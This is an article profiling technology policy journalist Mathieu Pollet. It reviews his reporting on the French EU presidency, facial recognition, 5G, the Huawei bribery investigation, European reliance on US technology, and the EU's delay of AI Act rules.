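# Mathieu Pollet, technology policy journalist at Euractiv and Politico Europe

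## Training, Euractiv and the move to Politico Europe

Mathieu Pollet is a journalist who covers technology policy for Politico Europe, the European edition of the American news organisation Politico. Pollet previously worked for Euractiv, a news organisation that specialises in European Union policy. The latest evidence of the Politico job is Pollet's byline on *EU capitals say deleting US tech is not realistic*, which Politico published on 9 February 2026. Pollet's education, journalism training and date of joining Politico are unconfirmed, as is whether Pollet has helped write Morning Tech, Politico Europe's daily technology policy newsletter.

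The earliest datable record of Pollet's career is from early 2022, when Euractiv called Pollet "our correspondent" in the notes to an episode of *The Tech Brief*, its podcast on European technology policy. The undated notes describe France's EU Council presidency as newly begun and the French presidential election as still to come, which places the episode between January and April 2022. Pollet was still at Euractiv after the Champions League football final in Paris on 28 May that year, because *Champions League Spurs Facial Recognition Debate*, an article about the final, identifies its author as a Euractiv tech correspondent. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank in Washington, republished the article. By 21 August 2025 Pollet was writing for Politico, which published Pollet's *3 big fights brewing for Europe's telecom rescue plan* (2025). Pollet moved to Politico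 at some point in the three years between.

The article index Journa, in its entry for Pollet's February 2026 piece, lists the French service of the broadcaster Euronews alongside Politico. It gives no date or title for the Euronews work, which could have come before, during or after Pollet's time at Euractiv. The index omits Euractiv, so its list of Pollet's employers is incomplete.

### The outlets and their readers

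Euractiv dates from 1999 and publishes policy news for free in 12 languages. It says its readers include politicians, officials, businesses, other journalists and campaign groups. Most of these readers have a stake in the laws under discussion, and much of the coverage follows a bill from one stage to the next.

Politico Europe started in 2015 and competes with Euractiv for many of the same readers. In a profile on the German Marshall Fund's *Digital Media Partnership* page, Politico says it writes for decision-makers in the public and private sectors. Its paid subscription service, Politico Pro, sells newsletters, alerts and analysis to organisations that need to follow policy as it happens. For example, Haeck, a senior technology reporter at Politico, posted that the European Commission was planning new ways to fund defence start-ups and directed readers to the Pro site for a leaked draft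 of the strategy. A lobbyist or civil servant who sees such a draft has time to argue for changes before the Commission publishes the final version.

The paywall also limits the public record of a Politico reporter's work, because open article indexes list pieces from the public site but may never include those published only for Pro subscribers.

Journalists move between the two newsrooms in both directions. Matthew Karnitschnig wrote for Politico Europe and *The Wall Street Journal* before Euractiv appointed him editor-in-chief.

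### How the EU makes a law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts a proposed law. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of national government ministers, then each settle their own position. Their negotiators meet with the Commission in talks called trilogues to agree on a single text, which becomes law only if both Parliament and Council approve it.

The Council presidency rotates between countries every six months, and France took it over from Slovenia on 1 January 2022. As Maurice (2022) explained in *The Challenges of the French Presidency of the Council*, the job consists mainly of chairing the ministers' meetings, though it also gives the country a chance to promote its own priorities. The presidency also negotiates for the Council in trilogues. It can move a file up the agenda and press for a deal, but it still needs the support of enough other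 governments and of the Parliament.

Two laws dominated the French term. The Digital Markets Act aims to keep digital markets competitive, and the Digital Services Act regulates online content and services. The Commission presented both on 15 December 2020, according to *Digital Services Act ('DSA') and Digital Markets Act ('DMA')* (2022), a post by the consultancy Public Matters. National ministers adopted the Council's position on both on 25 November 2021, according to Agence Europe's *French Presidency's priorities centre around DSA, DMA and cybersecurity*. Trilogues on the Digital Markets Act opened on 11 January 2022, and Public Matters reported that the negotiators hoped to finish as early as 29 March. France therefore took over the file when the slow work inside each institution was mostly done, and almost all the negotiations between the institutions fell within its six months.

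### Covering the French presidency

President Emmanuel Macron had set the target in a speech on 9 December 2021, when he said that France wanted both laws completed during its presidency, according to Euractiv's *France to prioritise digital regulation, tech sovereignty during EU Council presidency* (2021). The article's byline is Euractiv France, the outlet's French operation, with no individual reporter named. The other priority in its headline, technological sovereignty, meant making Europe less dependent on foreign technology suppliers. Agence Europe also listed cybersecurity, artificial intelligence, access to good-quality data, digital identity, and a long-running proposal on privacy in electronic communications as business for the six months.

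Pollet wrote about the programme in "Digital Dirigisme To Dominate France's EU Presidency", which CEPA lists on *Mathieu's Content*, its page of pieces under Pollet's name. *Dirigisme* is the French tradition of the state steering the economy. According to CEPA's one-line summary, Pollet argued that France would push hard to regulate the large American technology companies and to promote European sovereignty in technology. The summary refers to the presidency of the European Council, but France was chairing the Council of the EU, which is made up of ministers. The European Council is made up of national leaders and has its own president, who does not rotate every six months. CEPA does not state where the article first ran, so it is safer to treat it as work from Pollet's time as a Brussels technology correspondent than as a confirmed Euractiv piece.

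The forecast about regulation held up well. Negotiators reached deals on both laws before the French presidency ended on 30 June. A 6 July message on a mailing list of ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names, described the two acts as passed under the French presidency, although formal adoption came after it. The message linked to a Euractiv review of the six months, "What to take away from the French EU presidency on digital issues", whose author is unconfirmed. Sovereignty is much harder to judge because it is a direction of policy, and ministers had no single text to pass or reject.

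In the podcast episode, Euractiv had Pollet discuss what France wanted from the digital agenda and how its presidential election in April 2022 would influence its presidency of the EU Council. The election fell about halfway through France's term, which gave Macron a reason to want visible results early. It also meant that France's political direction might change with two months of the term left.

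This was more than a theoretical concern because Macron faced the far-right candidate Marine Le Pen in the second round. A second article on the CEPA page, "Le Pen and Fortress France: 'Au Revoir Facebook'", covered her technology policy, which the summary describes as a mixture of hostility to Big Tech and protectionism. CEPA again names no original publisher. Together, this article and the piece on *dirigisme* suggest that the two candidates were closer on American technology companies than on most subjects. Both wanted to constrain them, but Macron was trying to do it through common EU rules, whereas Pollet's headline associates Le Pen with a "Fortress France".

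### Facial recognition after the Paris final

The Champions League article is the one that CEPA explicitly credits to Euractiv, and its full text is still available. It starts with the disorder at the Stade de France, where the match between Real Madrid and Liverpool kicked off 35 minutes late, police used tear gas, and thousands of Liverpool supporters with valid tickets queued for hours at a handful of understaffed gates. The article attributed the delay to people trying to enter with fake tickets, the explanation circulating at the time. Later inquiries placed much more of the blame on the organisers and the police.

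Some French politicians concluded that the police needed facial recognition. Christian Estrosi, the conservative mayor of Nice, argued that officers could not safely arrest one or two thousand fans in a crowd, but that software could identify the dangerous ones and police could pick them up at home early the next morning. He called the CNIL, the French data protection authority, a "dusty institution" for standing in the way. The country's football authorities supported him, and the approaching 2024 Paris Olympics gave the argument some urgency.

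The article contrasted this with a trial at the 2017 final in Wales, where the system issued 2,470 alerts, of which 173 proved justified. CEPA's text calls this a 92% false-positive rate, though the two figures work out at 93%. The percentage is the share of *alerts* that were wrong and does not measure how often the software misjudged a face. When a camera scans a very large crowd for a small number of wanted people, even a low error rate per face will produce more false alarms than real matches. Wrongly flagging roughly 2,300 people is a fair objection to using the technology at a stadium, but it is weaker evidence that the software itself was poor.

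According to the article, French and EU rules already allowed exceptions to the prohibition on facial recognition, for instance on grounds of important public interest, but not for checking fans at a stadium entrance. In February 2021 the CNIL had warned the football club FC Metz over an experiment using the technology to spot people with stadium bans. The club had no right to process biometric data, which can identify people by their bodies, for that purpose.

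Pollet then followed the dispute to Brussels, where Parliament and Council were examining the Commission's proposal for the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. The draft prohibited the police from using "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places, with some exceptions. That covered identifying people live as they pass a camera, but arguably not going through recorded footage after the match to make arrests at dawn. The ban as drafted might therefore have left part of Estrosi's plan untouched. The article does not discuss this, which is probably the largest gap in an otherwise careful piece.

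Members of the Parliament were divided over facial recognition. In October 2021 they had adopted a resolution calling for a ban with no exceptions, by what the article describes as an overwhelming majority. The resolution had political weight but was not binding. Conservative members had tried to amend it by replacing a moratorium on the technology in public spaces with a promise to respect fundamental rights. Tom Vandenkendelaere, a Belgian Christian Democrat, warned against throwing the baby out with the bathwater. Pollet predicted that facial recognition would be one of the central questions in the final negotiations. It was, and the final law kept a ban with exceptions for certain police uses.

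### At Politico Europe

Pollet's known Politico articles continue his interests from 2022, prominently telecoms and Europe's reliance on American technology, and also cover the AI Act. His February 2026 article is about technological sovereignty, which France had promoted during its Council presidency and which had since become a practical problem for governments across the EU.

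## Reporting on telecoms, Huawei and dependence on US technology

Journa lists Pollet as the sole author of an August 2025 article on a planned telecoms law and a February 2026 article on American technology. Politico also covered 5G, the Huawei bribery investigation and the satellite network Starlink in spring 2025, but the authorship of those articles is unconfirmed. It is also unconfirmed whether Pollet has covered media freedom, disinformation or child safety online for Politico.

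### Standalone 5G

In March 2025 Politico reported that most Europeans who see a 5G icon on their phones are using a network that still depends on 4G. Infocom (2025), a Greek technology site, summarised the article, which combined usage data with the views of operators, equipment makers and regulators.

A mobile network has antennas, which exchange signals with phones, and a core, the computers that identify each user, route the traffic and set priorities. Most European operators added 5G antennas but kept their 4G core, a setup called non-standalone 5G. Politico compared it to putting a turbo engine in an old car. Standalone 5G also has a new core, which lets an operator promise a factory a connection with a set speed and very little delay. Networked robots need that kind of connection, though few phone users do.

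Politico put the share of Europeans connecting to standalone networks at 2%. The figure probably comes from the network-testing company Ookla. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* (2025) had discussed the company's data for the end of 2024 a few weeks earlier. Coverage was much higher, with standalone networks reaching 40% of Europe's population, compared with 45% in Asia-Pacific and 91% in North America. So Europe was only slightly behind Asia-Pacific in coverage. The bigger shortfall was in use, since only about one in twenty Europeans within reach of a standalone network was connected to one.

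Operators blamed EU regulation, fragmented national markets and strict limits on mergers, which they said reduce profits and discourage investment. They also mentioned the cost of the upgrade and the immaturity of the technology. European regulators told Politico that investors will not pay for large projects until industry shows that it wants the service. The low level of use among people who already have standalone coverage fits the regulators' explanation somewhat better, but it could also mean that operators had opened the new core to only a few of their customers.

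The article also reported progress in Europe, where nine commercial standalone networks had opened the year before and investment in fibre was among the highest in the world. But it described competitors moving faster. Many Chinese companies were using standalone 5G for work that cannot tolerate delays, and Reliance Jio in India had built a standalone network from the start.

Europe has made little progress since. In the last quarter of 2025, only 2.8% of European 5G connections were on standalone networks, compared with almost a third in North America and more than 80% in China, according to Ericsson's *5G Standalone is critical to Europe's competitiveness*. Ericsson sells the equipment and would benefit from a faster upgrade, but its figure for Europe is close to the one Politico used. A shortage of radio frequencies probably doesn't explain the lag, since EU countries had assigned 75.3%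 of the harmonised 5G spectrum by 2025. IEEE ComSoc's *5G in Europe* points out that spectrum alone does not produce standalone networks. Operators also have to pay for the new core, cloud computing and automation.

### The planned telecoms law

The operators' complaints are the background to Pollet's August 2025 article on the Digital Networks Act, the Commission's plan to rewrite EU telecoms law. The article's headline mentions "3 big fights", but it is unconfirmed what these were or what evidence Pollet had for them.

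The headline also calls the law a "rescue plan", which implies that the industry needs rescuing. GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body, makes that case in *Mobile Investment Needs in Europe* (2026). Mobile download speeds in Europe averaged 86 megabits per second in 2025, against 141 in North America, 165 in China and 238 in the Gulf states. GSMA says investment per subscriber in Europe has been consistently lower than in rich countries elsewhere for 15 years, and names the market and regulatory environment as a key factor.

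The speeds are good evidence that Europe is behind, but much weaker evidence of why. China's operators belong to the state, and Gulf governments own large stakes in theirs, so we can't learn much from either about what private European companies would do with lighter rules or more mergers. North America is the fairer comparison, and the gap in speed is smaller there.

### The Huawei investigation

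Huawei, a Chinese company, is one of the world's largest makers of mobile network equipment. On 13 March 2025 Belgian federal prosecutors announced several arrests in an investigation into whether Huawei had bribed members of the European Parliament. Petrequin (2025) reported in *Belgium arrests suspects in bribery probe involving Huawei and European Parliament* that the arrests coincided with an investigation by the newspaper *Le Soir* and other media into the company's lobbyists.

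The prosecutors suspected that bribes had been paid regularly since 2021 under the guise of ordinary lobbying. The allegations concerned fifteen current and former members and staff, mainly from Italy and Eastern Europe, who allegedly received money and paid trips in return for political support, according to Belga's *Huawei reiterates 'zero tolerance' for corruption amid EU bribery allegations*. Police carried out 21 searches. A few days later, prosecutors charged four people with active corruption and involvement in a criminal organisation, and a fifth with money laundering, according to Reuters' *Five charged in European Parliament Huawei bribery probe*. The prosecutors did not name any of the five.

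Huawei told the news agency AFP that it "has a zero-tolerance policy towards corruption or other wrongdoing" and complies with the law, according to JURIST's *Belgium prosecutors conduct 21 searches in corruption investigation against China Huawei* (2025). Parliament temporarily banned the company's representatives from its premises.

#### The 2021 letter about 5G

The investigation connects to telecoms policy through a letter that members of Parliament sent to three European Commissioners in February 2021. Its eight signatories urged the Commission not to ban foreign 5G equipment on national security grounds, according to MaltaToday's *European Parliament upholds Daniel Attard's immunity effectively shutting down Huawei bribery probe*.

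Prosecutors allege that Fulvio Martusciello, an Italian conservative and the letter's first signatory, was its main supporter and received payment for it through complex financial channels designed to hide the arrangement. Their case concerns the alleged payment, since Members often write to Commissioners and can legally argue for open competition in 5G. According to the European Parliament's decision on the *Request for the waiver of the immunity of Fulvio Martusciello* (2026), which describes the allegations, investigators appear to have traced the letter from its drafting through its distribution to the invoices.

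Prosecutors also point to amendments that Martusciello tabled to a resolution on competition policy in early 2021, which they believe favoured Huawei. They allege that he also tried to win votes by helping students from his constituency join the Huawei Academy. Martusciello denies involvement.

#### The immunity votes

Belgian prosecutors needed Parliament's permission to go further. While Parliament is in session, EU rules protect its members from detention and legal proceedings in every member country except their own. Il Post's *Il Parlamento Europeo ha revocato l'immunità a Fulvio Martusciello di Forza Italia* (2026) notes an exception for members caught in the act.

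In the spring of 2025, the prosecutors asked Parliament to waive the immunity of five members. Euronews (2026) reported that one of them, Giusi Princi, came off the list at once because she had not been a member at the time of the alleged conduct. Parliament voted on the other four on 16 June 2026. It lifted Martusciello's immunity by 344 votes to 234, with 25 abstentions, according to Eunews' *Huawei case* (2026), and kept the immunity of Salvatore De Meo, Daniel Attard and Nikola Minchev.

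The cases against De Meo and Attard were much weaker. De Meo, from the same Italian party as Martusciello, had attended a dinner in Brussels in June 2024 that Huawei allegedly organised and paid for. Prosecutors later added that he had received a gift there and appeared in a promotional video for Huawei, and that the company had invested in his constituency in return for public support. They did not know what the dinner cost. The European Parliament's *Request for the waiver of the immunity of Salvatore De Meo* (2026) found a "flagrant scarcity of concrete elements" in the request, and the prosecutors' later answers did not resolve the doubts.

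Attard, a Maltese Socialist, watched a football match in September 2024 from a stadium box that Huawei allegedly rented through an intermediary for €45,000 a season. In September 2025 the prosecutors added allegations against him, but in March 2026 they withdrew these as a case of mistaken identity, according to the European Parliament's *Request for the waiver of the immunity of Daniel Attard* (2026). MaltaToday reported that the suspicious bank transactions belonged to another Daniel Attard, a lawyer and village mayor with Chinese clients. The MEP had himself asked Parliament to lift his immunity so that he could clear his name.

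In both cases Parliament said the uncertainty might even indicate *fumus persecutionis*, the suspicion that a prosecution aims to damage someone politically. It found no sign of this in Martusciello's case. There, prosecutors had given an account of how money was connected to a political act, while in the other two cases they had mostly cited hospitality.

The votes did not decide whether anyone was guilty. Fakti.bg noted that a waiver does not imply wrongdoing, and all the members named in the investigation have denied any. On the day of the vote, Il Post reported that neither Martusciello nor De Meo had yet been accused of a specific crime.

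### Removing Chinese equipment

The 2021 letter asked the Commission not to exclude foreign suppliers, but EU policy has since moved towards excluding them. The German Marshall Fund's *TransatlanTech Insider* reported in February 2026 that the EU had presented a new toolbox for the security of technology supply chains. The Commission is concerned that a government could use a supplier under its influence to spy on or disrupt a network.

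By September the dispute was about binding rules to keep "high-risk" suppliers out of European networks. Seventeen telecoms chief executives warned that the proposal could cost their industry up to €40 billion, according to Euronews' *European telecoms execs push back against planned Huawei crackdown* (2026). The number is an upper limit and comes from the companies that would have to pay, so it is best to treat it as their opening position. But the EU wants operators both to replace working Huawei antennas and to build the new core that standalone 5G needs, and money spent on the first is not available for the second.

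### Starlink in Ukraine

Ukraine's army relies much more immediately on a foreign supplier. Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX, connects Ukrainian troops, military bases and hospitals. In April 2025 Politico reported that Europe had no replacement ready if Musk switched it off. The report was based mainly on an interview with Eva Berneke, then chief executive of the French-British satellite operator Eutelsat. European Pravda's *Eutelsat admits it cannot yet replace Starlink for Ukraine* (2025) describes the interview.

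Berneke said that dependence on Starlink could "be decided in the White House or Mar-a-Lago", President Donald Trump's private residence. But she admitted that Eutelsat could not take over all of Ukraine's connectivity and could only serve some critical government uses. Her admission is more convincing because she was in talks about EU funding at the time and had reason to exaggerate what her company could do.

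The numbers support her. Both companies fly their satellites in low orbit, close enough to the ground to keep delays short enough for piloting drones. But Starlink had more than 7,000 satellites and Eutelsat about 600. Starlink offered between 23 and 490 times as much bandwidth over Ukraine, depending on the use, so even at the low end Eutelsat could not fully replace it.

A backup for the most important sites was more realistic. Berneke told Politico that a couple of thousand terminals in critical locations would be a reasonable reserve. Eutelsat had fewer than a thousand terminals in Ukraine, while Starlink had roughly 50,000, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Germany funds Eutelsat internet in Ukraine as Musk tensions rise*. The German government was paying for Eutelsat's terminals, and Berneke hoped to have between 5,000 and 10,000 in the country within weeks.

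Musk has said that he would never disconnect Ukraine's military, even if he disagreed with the country's policies. He may well be sincere, but Berneke was also worried about the American government, and Musk cannot make promises on its behalf.

### How the United States could cut Europe off

The same worry applies to the office software and cloud services that European governments use. Google, Microsoft and Amazon control two-thirds of Europe's cloud market, according to Fakti.bg's *EU will continue to depend on American digital technologies*. A shutdown would happen through legal measures that the companies then carried out, although people who fear one often talk about a "kill switch" and no single switch exists.

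If a European ministry keeps its email and files on an American company's cloud, the company controls the accounts, licences and software updates, even if the servers are in Frankfurt or Dublin. If the US president then sanctions a person or organisation by executive order, American companies are barred from providing them with services. The order applies wherever the servers are, and the company faces penalties in the US if it ignores the ban, so it disables the accounts. Users immediately lose their email and shared files. Programs on their own computers may run for longer, but gradually become unsafe without updates.

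Something like this has already happened on a small scale. The International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, lost access to his Microsoft email account after the Trump administration sanctioned him, according to heise online's *Digital hostage*. Microsoft has said it never suspended its services to the court as a whole.

The case shows that sanctions can reach a single official through an email provider. Cutting off a whole country would also hurt the United States, because American companies would lose some of their best customers. The Finnish government told Politico that it had simulated an American shutdown of critical services and found that the effects would be "far-reaching", but that the American economy would also suffer massive damage. A general shutdown is therefore unlikely as a deliberate policy. Narrow sanctions against a court, an agency or a few officials would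 do the United States much less harm, and are probably the more realistic danger.

### What governments told Politico

Finland's answer was part of the survey behind Pollet's February 2026 article. Politico sent questions to all 27 EU governments and used their official replies as its evidence.

Lithuania's economy minister answered that a complete technological break was not realistic and would not serve Europe's strategic interests. Latvia gave a similar answer. Both countries face Russian cyberattacks and regard American technology as part of their defence. Germany's digital ministry called a complete replacement of foreign services "neither possible nor necessary", according to Fakti.bg. heise online, a German technology site, reported only that the ministry thought it impossible in the short to medium term, which sounds more regretful. Finland's finance ministry thought giving up American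 services was possible, but not soon.

The headline attributes this view to "EU capitals", but Fakti.bg lists replies from only eight governments: Germany, Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Ireland, Belgium and Luxembourg. Four of them border Russia, and Ireland hosts the European headquarters of several large American technology companies, so these five have unusually strong reasons to stay close to the United States. France, the most prominent supporter of technological sovereignty, is not on the list. The survey is good evidence of what the eight governments think, but not that most EU capitals agree with them.

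Some military officials share their doubts. One told the *Financial Times* that talk of technological sovereignty was "not realistic or helpful" because most European military platforms rely on American systems in the background, according to Gizmodo's *Military Leaders Warn European War on American Big Tech Comes With Real Security Risks*.

Supporters of separation warn first of blackmail. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technological sovereignty, has warned that other powers can use Europe's dependencies against it. Schaefer (2026), in *How the EU became a digital colony*, reported that Trump's push to acquire Greenland had turned an abstract concern into a strategic one, and that lawmakers and analysts were calling for European-made technology. Parliament had adopted a resolution on the subject on 22 January, less than three weeks before Pollet's article.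 The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on European technological sovereignty* (2026) describes the resolution as a strong call for an industrial policy that covers the whole digital value chain.

The two camps disagree less than it seems, because they are often answering different questions. Lithuania and Germany rejected a *complete* break, and few serious advocates propose one. *Get over your X*, a paper from the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, argues that Europe needs "just enough" of its own capacity in space, chips, cloud computing and AI to escape its dependence, not a whole new technology industry. A government could accept that and still give Politico the same answer as Germany. The harder disagreement is about which services to replace first, how much to pay for them and how much American retaliation to risk.

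Some governments have begun with the easier replacements. The Soufan Center's *Europe Technological Decoupling* (2026) reported in late February that efforts to replace US technology were gaining momentum. France has told its officials to switch from Microsoft Teams and Zoom to a domestic system. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein is moving to open-source software, whose code anyone can inspect and maintain. The International Criminal Court has started using OpenDesk, an open-source office suite that the German government backs. These changes would protect email, documents and meetings against a sudden order from Washington, but they do little about cloud computing or satellites, where European suppliers are much further behind.

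## Reporting on the delay of the EU's AI rules

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president who warned about Europe's technological dependence, also oversees the AI Act. On 6 June 2025 she told EU digital ministers in Luxembourg that the Commission might delay parts of the law, and Politico reported the remark. Pollet may have written the article with a colleague for Politico Pro, but the free copies carry no byline, so Pollet's role and the colleague's name are unconfirmed.

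### What Virkkunen said

Virkkunen said that if standards and guidelines were not ready in time, "we should not rule out postponing some parts of the ...". The quotation comes from *EU could postpone flagship AI rules, tech chief says* (2025), a summary of the Politico story by the Azerbaijani news agency Report. The summary does not give a new date or specify which parts she had in mind.

Ministers discussed the idea in a public session, according to Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen does not rule out delay in implementation*, so the information did not come from a leak. Other reporters heard the same words, and Bertuzzi (2025) published *EU's Virkkunen doesn't 'rule out' postponing parts of the AI Act* on the regulatory news service MLex that afternoon. MLex had already reported in May that the Commission was considering a "stop-the-clock" measure, which would pause the countdown to the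 rules taking effect. The new development on 6 June was that Virkkunen acknowledged the possibility in public.

Politico also interviewed Dariusz Standerski, Poland's junior digital minister, who had put the delay on the agenda and chaired the session because Poland held the Council presidency. He said a postponement could be reasonable while the details were still unknown, but that it would be in vain to delay enforcement for 12 months "and do nothing in the meantime." PYMNTS's *Possible Delay in Implementing EU AI Act Now Formally on the Table* (2025) quotes him and describes Germany as "very open" to more time. Czechia asked for the longest delay, at least two years.

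The Politico story also described fierce lobbying over the rules, including by the Trump administration. The late standards behind Virkkunen's condition were a real problem, but they also gave the Commission a technical reason for a delay that companies and Washington wanted anyway.

### Why the standards matter

The AI Act has two main groups of high-risk systems. Annex III lists uses such as hiring and policing, where the AI is usually a stand-alone product. Annex I covers AI built into goods that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts, toys and medical devices. Under the original timetable, the rules for the first group were to start on 2 August 2026 and those for the second on 2 August 2027, according to Inside Global Tech's *European Commission Hints at Delaying the AI Act* (2025).

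The AI Act states its requirements in general terms. Software that ranks job applicants must be suitably accurate, for example, but the Act sets no minimum score and no method for measuring accuracy. Harmonised standards are meant to supply that detail. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), a paper on software that reads emotions from faces, explains that once the EU has listed a standard in its Official Journal, a system certified to it gains a "presumption of conformity". This means regulators start from the assumption that the system meets the matching requirements of the Act.

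Without a standard, the maker of the hiring software has to choose its own tests and later persuade a regulator that they were good enough. It may pay for a year of testing and still learn that the regulator expected something else.

The Commission asked Europe's standards organisations for the documents in 2023. CEN-CENELEC, which brings together 34 national standards bodies, was supposed to finish by August 2025 but moved the date to 2026, Euronews reported. The original plan left companies only a year to apply the standards before the first high-risk deadline, and the delay could use up most or all of that year. PYMNTS attributed the delay to the breadth of the work and a lack of established technical practice in some areas.

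Companies could still comply without the standards, but the delay made compliance more expensive and less certain. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, told Euronews that the standards "are not mandatory" and that the Commission might offer temporary guidance to fill the gap. Makers of biometric systems were in a harder position because the original Act let them assess their own products only if they followed harmonised standards or equivalent Commission specifications. Otherwise, they needed an outside body to do it.

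### From a condition to a fixed date

Within a month of the Luxembourg meeting, the Commission appeared to rule out a delay. Airbus, the French AI company Mistral and other firms had signed an open letter asking for a two-year delay, according to *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline* from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Uuk reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter* on 8 July 2025 that Regnier responded to the calls for a pause with "no stop the clock", "no grace period" and "no pause".

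The next set of rules, which covers general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, started on time on 2 August. Politico's June story had pointed out that the code of practice for these rules was still missing, and PYMNTS reported that it had been due by 2 May. The Commission released the code in July and did not postpone any rules.

The standards for high-risk systems were further behind. In October Denmark's digital minister, Caroline Stage Olsen, whose country by then held the Council presidency, was still asking for a pause. CEN and CENELEC announced exceptional measures to speed up their work, according to Uuk's issue of 3 November. On 19 November, the date given in the Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act.

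The proposal closely followed the condition that Virkkunen had set in June. In a statement quoted by the trade publication Capacity, the Commission said companies would have to apply the high-risk rules only once the necessary standards and support tools existed, which would give them up to 16 more months. For stand-alone systems, the rules would apply by December 2027 at the latest, 16 months after August 2026.

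Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, kept the extra time but dropped the condition and wanted fixed dates instead. Parliament adopted its position in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99* from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI.

| High-risk systems | Original start | New start | Delay |
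|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Built into regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

A fixed date is easier to plan for because companies do not have to guess when the Commission will declare the standards ready. But it also means the delay no longer depends on the standards, which were its original justification. If the standards arrive early, the rules for hiring software will still not apply until December 2027. If they are late again, companies will face a deadline without standards, as they did in 2025.

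#### The failed talks and the final law

The negotiators had agreed on the dates but failed to reach a deal in April. They talked for 12 hours, from 28 April into the next morning, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*. They disagreed about Annex I. The centre-right in Parliament, backed by Germany, wanted makers of machinery and medical devices to follow their own sectors' safety laws instead of the AI Act. Several governments and the centre-left objected, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*.

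German Chancellor Friedrich Merz had pushed for the cuts, but his coalition partner, the Social Democrats, wrote to their European colleagues the day before the talks and urged them to resist. They argued that the changes would leave gaps in protection and help foreign companies more than European ones.

The failure put the whole delay at risk, because the August 2026 deadline was already law and would take effect unless the EU changed it in time. Negotiators reached a provisional agreement on 7 May. Parliament approved it on 16 June, the same day it voted on the Huawei immunity cases. The agreement passed by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. Abstentions had risen more than sevenfold since March. The concessions on industrial AI may explain some of them, though the vote totals do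 not show why members abstained.

Those concessions gave the centre-right part of what it wanted. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, the Council of the EU's press release on the final law, machinery no longer falls directly under the Act. The Commission can instead add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI through the machinery rules. Medical devices, toys, lifts and watercraft stay under the Act, but the Commission can limit how it applies where a sector's own law has similar requirements for AI. The package also tightened the Act by banning, from December 2026, AI that makes sexual deepfakes of real people without their consent or child sexual abuse material.

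The Council of the EU adopted the law on 29 June, and its *Voting result* (2026) records that the vote took place at a meeting of employment and health ministers. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, lists the law as Regulation 2026/1744, published on 24 July. It took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, six days before the deadline it was meant to postpone.

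The June 2025 story holds up well against this record. It correctly gave the reason for a delay and its scale, "some parts" of the Act, before the Commission had proposed anything. Anyone who took Regnier's July denial as final would have been misled. But the story was an accurate report of a public remark, and it did not predict that the EU would drop the condition and delay the rules regardless.

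### Was the delay justified?

Supporters' main argument for a delay was legal certainty. "If they can't comply, what's the point?" Stage Olsen asked in Agence Europe's *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause*. She overstated the problem, since the standards were voluntary, but a small company without a large legal department would probably have struggled to comply without them.

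Other things were missing besides the standards. In June 2025, some countries had yet to choose a lead authority to enforce the Act, according to IAPP's *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear*. The introduction to the amending law, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Règlement 2026/1744* (2026), gives this as a reason for the change, linking problems with national supervision and conformity assessment to a heavier compliance burden than lawmakers had expected.

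In December 2025 Patrick Van Eecke, a partner at the law firm Cooley, told Politico that compliance work done then could go to waste if the rules changed. Companies were freezing their preparations, according to Cooley's *'Pure Regulatory Chaos'* (2025), which does not name the Politico article's author. The missing standards had created some of the uncertainty, but the proposed delay created more. Once the Commission had suggested a later date, cautious companies had good reason to stop work, and each month of stopped work made the original deadline harder to meet. This was part of why the delay had become difficult to refuse by the spring of 2026.

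An IAPP opinion article, *Don't abandon our values*, opposed a pause as "a loss of nerve" and argued that the EU should fix implementation problems directly. When the Commission published its plan, experts and members of Parliament told Euronews that they regretted the retreat (Armangau, 2025, *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027*). *Europe Pauses Some AI Regulations* reported that consumer groups worried about weaker safety standards, while the AI industry generally welcomed the flexibility.

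According to the official text, the changes do not reduce protection. For stand-alone systems, that fairly describes most of the duties that will eventually apply, but it leaves out the delay. Someone rejected by hiring software in early 2027 can still use data protection and discrimination law, but the software's maker does not yet have to meet the Act's requirements on accuracy, risk management or human oversight.

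Some of the delay's effects will last beyond 2027. The Act generally exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the rules begin to apply, unless their makers later change the design significantly. A later start therefore exempts more systems, some of which may stay in use for years. This seems a more serious objection to the delay than its length of 16 months.

A delay also risks rewarding companies that did nothing. Firms that waited have gained more than a year and saved the money that competitors spent early on lawyers and testing. Capacity reported a warning that postponement leads to complacency and then a scramble at the deadline, as happened with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Standerski, who favoured a delay, had made a similar point to Politico in June 2025.

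On balance, there was a good case for some delay, because the EU had failed to provide the tools it had promised. The case for fixed dates, rather than dates tied to those tools, was weaker. Fixed dates help companies plan, but they leave it to the standards bodies and national governments to use the extra time well, and both had already missed deadlines.

### Pollet's other articles on AI

Only one of the five articles that CEPA and Journa list under Pollet's name, the 2022 piece on facial recognition, deals with the AI Act. If Pollet did co-write the June 2025 story, the count would be two out of six. Neither list is complete, so the true share could be quite different.

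Other Politico reporters covered much of the later dispute. Newsletter #101 credits Pieter Haeck with the story on the failed April talks. It also credits him with two stories, one co-written with Kathryn Carlson, about Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities from the American company Anthropic. It credits no stories to Pollet, but one issue of a fortnightly newsletter is a small sample.

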